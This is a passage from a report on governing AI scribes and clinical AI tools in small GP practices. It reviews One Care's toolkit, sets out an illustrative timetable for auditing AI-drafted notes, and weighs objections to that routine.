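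A fault discovered later is harder to deal with, because the practice has to find the patients it may have affected. If every AI-drafted note contains the line NHS England recommends, the manager can search for it and list the notes from the relevant dates. The doctors can then check patients on high-risk drugs first. Without that line, they would have to guess which notes the scribe had drafted.

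The plan should also cover the end of the contract. The checklist in One Care's toolkit, which came from the NHS board in Devon, tells practices to make sure they lose no data if they leave a supplier and to keep the notice period easy to find.

### What the published toolkits settle

One Care wrote its toolkit after a pilot in 51 practices, so it fits general practice much better than guidance written for hospital boards. It specifies who approves tools, what to tell patients before a recording and which documents a practice needs. One Care asks practices to review the hazard log weekly at first and then at least fortnightly, hold a safety review every quarter and renew the AI policy each year. At 20 minutes each, fortnightly log reviews would take each attendee nearly nine hours a year.

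It contains far less about checking. The checklist includes a step to "agree on how clinicians review/approve AI-generated notes" but gives no method. It also includes steps to monitor accuracy and to decide after the pilot whether to expand, refine or pause, but gives no sample size or threshold. The suggested survey questions cover stress, eye contact and paperwork, so a practice could complete the evaluation without learning how many errors its notes contain.

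In the pilot, some GPs who were used to writing all their notes in one sitting found it hard to finish each record straight after the consultation. To check their notes promptly, these doctors would have to reorganise their day, and a template can't do that for them.

American advice is similar. Physicians Practice's *8 ways to get your practice's AI house in order before 2027* (2026) points out that writing a policy on AI needs no technology budget. It mainly takes staff time, which a small practice may find harder to spare than money.

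### An illustrative routine for the example practice

The following page is an illustration, and no professional body has approved it. It assumes that the scribe can keep transcripts for a week. It also assumes that a neighbouring practice uses the same scribe, has a data sharing agreement and will exchange audits.

| When | What happens | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, and after any change | List every AI tool and its uses. Both doctors sign the approved list. | Manager | 2 hours at first |
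| After each visit | Jot down drugs and supplements started or stopped, allergies and the next step. Then open the draft, correct it and sign it before the half-day ends. | Doctor who saw the patient | 10 seconds plus the usual review |
| Before asking the reference tool about a diagnosis or treatment | Write a provisional answer in the chart. Ask the question without it, and record the AI's answer if it changes the plan. | Doctor asking | 15 seconds |
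| By midday | Read all results on the "always read" list, and five others from the bottom half of the ranking. | Doctor on duty | No extra reading, only a different order |
| By the end of the day | Read all remaining results. Check every drafted message before it goes out. | Doctor, with the nurse's help on messages | The usual review |
| Every Friday | Pick five signed notes at random and save their transcripts for the audit. | Manager | 10 minutes |
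| Every month | Audit the other practice's 20 notes. Discuss both audits by telephone, along with two cases in which a doctor rejected the AI's advice. | One doctor from each practice, in turn | 80 minutes plus a 30-minute call |
| Every three months | Work one morning without AI. Update the hazard log and the tool list. | Everyone | About 1 hour |
| At once | Pause a tool after a serious error, or after two important errors in 20 notes. Audit 20 extra notes after an update. | Anyone may pause it; both doctors decide when to resume | Varies |

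The daily notes and the monthly audit would take each doctor about two hours a month on top of ordinary review. The telephone call covers rejected advice because doctors can also err by ignoring sound warnings, as clinicians at Penda Health often did.

Two neighbouring practices can audit each other's notes in no more time than it takes to audit their own. They can do this even if they use different AI scribes, but they shouldn't combine their error counts.

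### Objections to the routine

The most serious objection is that nobody knows whether this routine would improve patients' health. The experiments on judging first used written cases and images, and the best of them found no overall advantage. The sampling arithmetic is sound, but it only shows how likely the practice is to notice a problem. Each doctor could instead use the two hours a month for about five more appointments, which might do patients more good. A practice that adopts the routine should treat it as a trial and drop any step that has not proved useful after a year, except the checks for rare, serious errors, because a year is too short to judge those.

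The routine may also fall short of guidance that requires review of every output. For notes and messages, it meets the AMA's rule, because a doctor reads each one before it is final and the audit adds a second check. The sorting program is the problem, because its ranking has already determined which results the doctors read last. New Zealand's guidance would probably allow that, but the strict reading of the World Medical Association's statement would not.

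Finally, a written routine can be used against the practice. If the doctors skip the audit for six months and a patient is harmed, the patient's lawyer can point out that they ignored their own standard. This is a good reason to write down only what the practice will do even in a bad week, even if that means auditing ten notes a month instead of 20. Finding no errors in ten notes rules out only error rates above about 30%, but over a year someone other than the author will still have read 120 notes.
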